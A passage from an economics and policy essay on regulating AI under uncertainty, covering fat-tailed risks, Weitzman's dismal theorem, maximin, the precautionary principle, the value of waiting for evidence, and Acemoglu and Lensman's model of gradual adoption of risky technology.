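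The first curve has a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The two curves are nearly the same for ordinary outcomes, so evidence about them cannot show which curve is right.

The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times less likely. The 1,000-death disaster adds 10 expected deaths a year, the 10,000-death disaster adds 20, the next adds 40, and so on. Counting disasters that kill up to 100,000 people gives a total of 70 expected deaths a year. Counting up to 100 million gives 630, more than half of them from the largest disaster. If each tenfold increase made disasters 20 times less likely instead, the totals would be 17.5 and about 20, so the cutoff would hardly matter.

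*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) extends the argument with a model in which people value an extra bit of income more and more as they approach ruin. Combined with a fat tail, this can make protection against disaster infinitely valuable. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". To get a finite answer, he had to add a number like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The policy advice depends heavily on that number.

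The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special circumstances, with both fat tails and strong aversion to risk. *Testing the dismal theorem* checked estimates from three climate models and found that two did not support the theorem. The third supported it only at low discount rates, and then with most but not all of the statistical methods.

For AI, the total stays finite if the analyst counts only people now alive, because the number of deaths cannot exceed the current population. Break-even analysis therefore still works, but the analyst must not leave out the largest disasters just because they look unlikely.

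The benefits may have a fat tail too. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) doubt that the risks of advanced AI are any closer to infinite than its benefits, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. An analyst who counts a small chance that AI destroys humanity should also count the small chance that it prevents extinction from another cause.

### Planning for the worst case

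Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give their probabilities. One response is the maximin rule, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The table compares two policies for a new model, using invented figures.

| Policy | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Expected value if the chance of danger is 1% |
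|---|---|---|---|
| Allow release now | Gain of $100 billion | Loss of $1,000 billion | Gain of $89 billion |
| Delay and test | Gain of $60 billion | Loss of $200 billion | Gain of $57 billion |

At a 1% chance of danger, releasing the model now has a higher expected value than delaying it. The two are equal at about 4.8%, and above that delaying is better. Under maximin, delaying is always better, even if the chance of danger is one in a billion.

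Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, therefore recommends maximin only in some situations. He builds on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner, and his conditions are roughly these:

- nobody can give reliable probabilities
- the worst outcome of one policy is much worse than the worst outcome of the other
- choosing the safer policy does not mean giving up very much.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Without such conditions, maximin leads to silly decisions. In one of Sunstein's examples, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, and following maximin would mean banning it. A society that faced many possible catastrophes could also spend everything on preventing one of them and have nothing left for more likely dangers.

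Safety tests for frontier models fit these conditions well because they offer some protection against a disaster at a low cost, about $90 million a year in the earlier illustration. A pause of several years fits them poorly, at least for people who expect AI to cure major diseases soon, because it would delay those cures. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

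He thinks complete ignorance is rare, because regulators can usually give a range. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing where in the range they fall. Forecasts of human extinction from AI also give a range, and a cheap rule could pass the cost-benefit test even at the low end. But these forecasts are opinions, so the true risk could lie below the range.

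### Can precaution forbid everything?

The precautionary principle also deals with dangers that science cannot yet measure. Kaivanto distinguishes three versions. The weak one comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger one, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, leaves out cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The strongest version forbids a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur".

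The strongest version of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including regulation. Nobody can prove that a new cancer-detection program will never do harm, or that keeping it out of hospitals is harmless. The principle gives an answer only if the regulator ignores one of these risks. Winter and Bullock give nuclear power as a real example. Strict rules made it expensive, and hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear plants would have prevented.

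The weak version avoids this problem because a regulator cannot know whether a measure is cost-effective without considering its cost. Kaivanto compares the expected cost of wrongly blocking a technology with the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. If one cost is far larger, the regulator should avoid that mistake. If the costs are closer, it should allow limited trials and watch the results. The trials are useful only if they help to distinguish dangerous technology from safe technology. Otherwise, the regulator might as well decide at once and risk the mistake with the lower expected cost.

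Uncertainty about probabilities strengthens the case for regulating frontier models first. A biased hiring program can ruin careers, but it is very unlikely to kill a million people, so its worst case cannot dominate the calculation as a frontier model's can. Some specialised biological models are an exception and deserve similar precautions. The argument supports tests, reports and security measures much more strongly than it supports long delays, because a delay could cost a great deal even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

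### When is it worth waiting?

A rule that passes the test today may still be worth postponing if it will be hard to repeal and better evidence is coming. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year for ten years. There is a 50% chance that frontier models are dangerous, in which case the rule prevents $6 billion of harm a year. After one year, everyone will know whether the models are dangerous. The table shows the expected net benefit of acting now and of waiting until then.

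| Situation | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repeal the rule | $10 billion | $18 billion |
| The government can repeal the rule after a year | $19 billion | $18 billion |
| Nobody can repeal the rule, and one early release causes all the harm | $10 billion | $0 |

In the first row, the government does better to wait, because waiting avoids the risk of paying for a useless rule for ten years. In the second, it can act at once and change its mind later. In the third, a developer releases a dangerous open-weight model during the first year, causing the full $60 billion of harm, and a rule adopted afterwards can't prevent any of it.

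US guidance on cost-benefit analysis already lets agencies consider postponing a decision until they have more data, and Sunstein notes that it also warns them about the cost of delay. An agency would need to weigh that cost against the benefit of waiting, which is difficult without the missing data.

### How quickly should society adopt a risky technology?

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a model of harm that is hard to reverse. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may also lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse, and some industries could not switch back if it did. An industry should adopt the technology when

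yearly gain in output > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × lifetime loss from being stuck

Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one does, it arrives after 20 years on average, so the chance in the first year is about 1%. After a disaster, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. An industry that would gain $1 billion a year should therefore adopt the technology at the start only if being unable to stop would cost it and the rest of society less than $200 billion. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so the limit rises to about $475 billion after 20 such years and about $1.2 trillion after 40.

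In the example, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. The formula implies that only about 3% of industries should have adopted the technology after 20 years, and 29% after 30. If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt later only when the harms are larger than the industry's whole output. When the harms are smaller, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

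The 40-year figure is not a forecast for AI. It comes from an example that assumes a disaster does damage worth one to five times the output of each affected industry every year. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) studied a case where people discover harms by using AI. Learning this way generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can stop using AI once they find a problem.

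Delaying the release of an AI system reveals more about some risks than others. Researchers discovered the bias in American hospital software by studying records of its use, so a longer wait before its launch would have taught them little. But a developer can test whether a model helps people make weapons before releasing its weights, and cannot take them back afterwards.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a dangerous technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A single tax on its use would slow adoption in every industry, but the wrong industries might still adopt it first. For instance, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous uses while leaving other industries free to use it. They see this as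 support for the EU's approach to high-risk uses.

That weakens the case for regulating only frontier developers. But the model describes a technology that could transform the whole economy, which doesn't fit credit scoring. It supports delaying the use of new frontier models in power grids more than it supports regulating every program on the EU's list.

### Preparing to regulate

Waiting for evidence helps only if the evidence arrives, and companies that would have to pay for a rule may prefer that it doesn't. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation of a product that was killing their customers. A government can reduce this problem by adopting rules that produce evidence, such as tests before release and reports of harm afterwards.

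It can also protect independent researchers. A researcher often has to get around a model's safeguards to find out how easily criminals could misuse it, and many companies forbid this in their terms of service. She could lose her account or face a lawsuit. A letter signed by 350 researchers and advocates in 2024 called for legal protection for good-faith research of this kind.

Winter and Bullock want governments to build their ability to regulate AI but avoid heavy rules for now. They would require frontier developers to report on their models and later to undergo audits. They would also protect employees who report dangers, pay for government testing and hire many more experts. Their main reason is that laws are hard to change, while competent agencies take years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

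They use California's vetoed SB 1047 to show how quickly a rule can go out of date. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1. The final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

Winter and Bullock say their proposals would hardly burden companies. They describe the federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 as requiring about five companies to each send an email every few months, which is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year.

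They are much less careful with public money. They would let governments spend almost unlimited sums on preparation, and argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost. Whether it would depends on the size of the benefit. A $10 billion programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even only if success lowers the chance of everyone in the United States dying by about 1 in 17,000. The programme might achieve that, but the case for funding it needs to include an explanation of how.

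A stronger agency could also regulate too early, or a government could use it against political opponents. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They prefer measures such as safety testing, which help a government protect people without making it much more able to threaten them.

Preparation alone does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model while the agency is still hiring. One response, which Winter and Bullock support, is to pass a strict rule now that takes effect only if a specified danger appears. This resembles the proposal for rules that start once compliance is cheap, except that the trigger is evidence of danger. It would avoid years of unnecessary costs if the danger never appeared, but it would work only if tests detected the danger before release.

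Timing therefore strengthens the case for starting with frontier models, because their release can be irreversible and requiring a few developers to report costs little. Timing is also a reason for governments to delay detailed rules for ordinary AI when users can easily stop using a faulty product, provided that somebody collects reports of harm from ordinary AI in the meantime.
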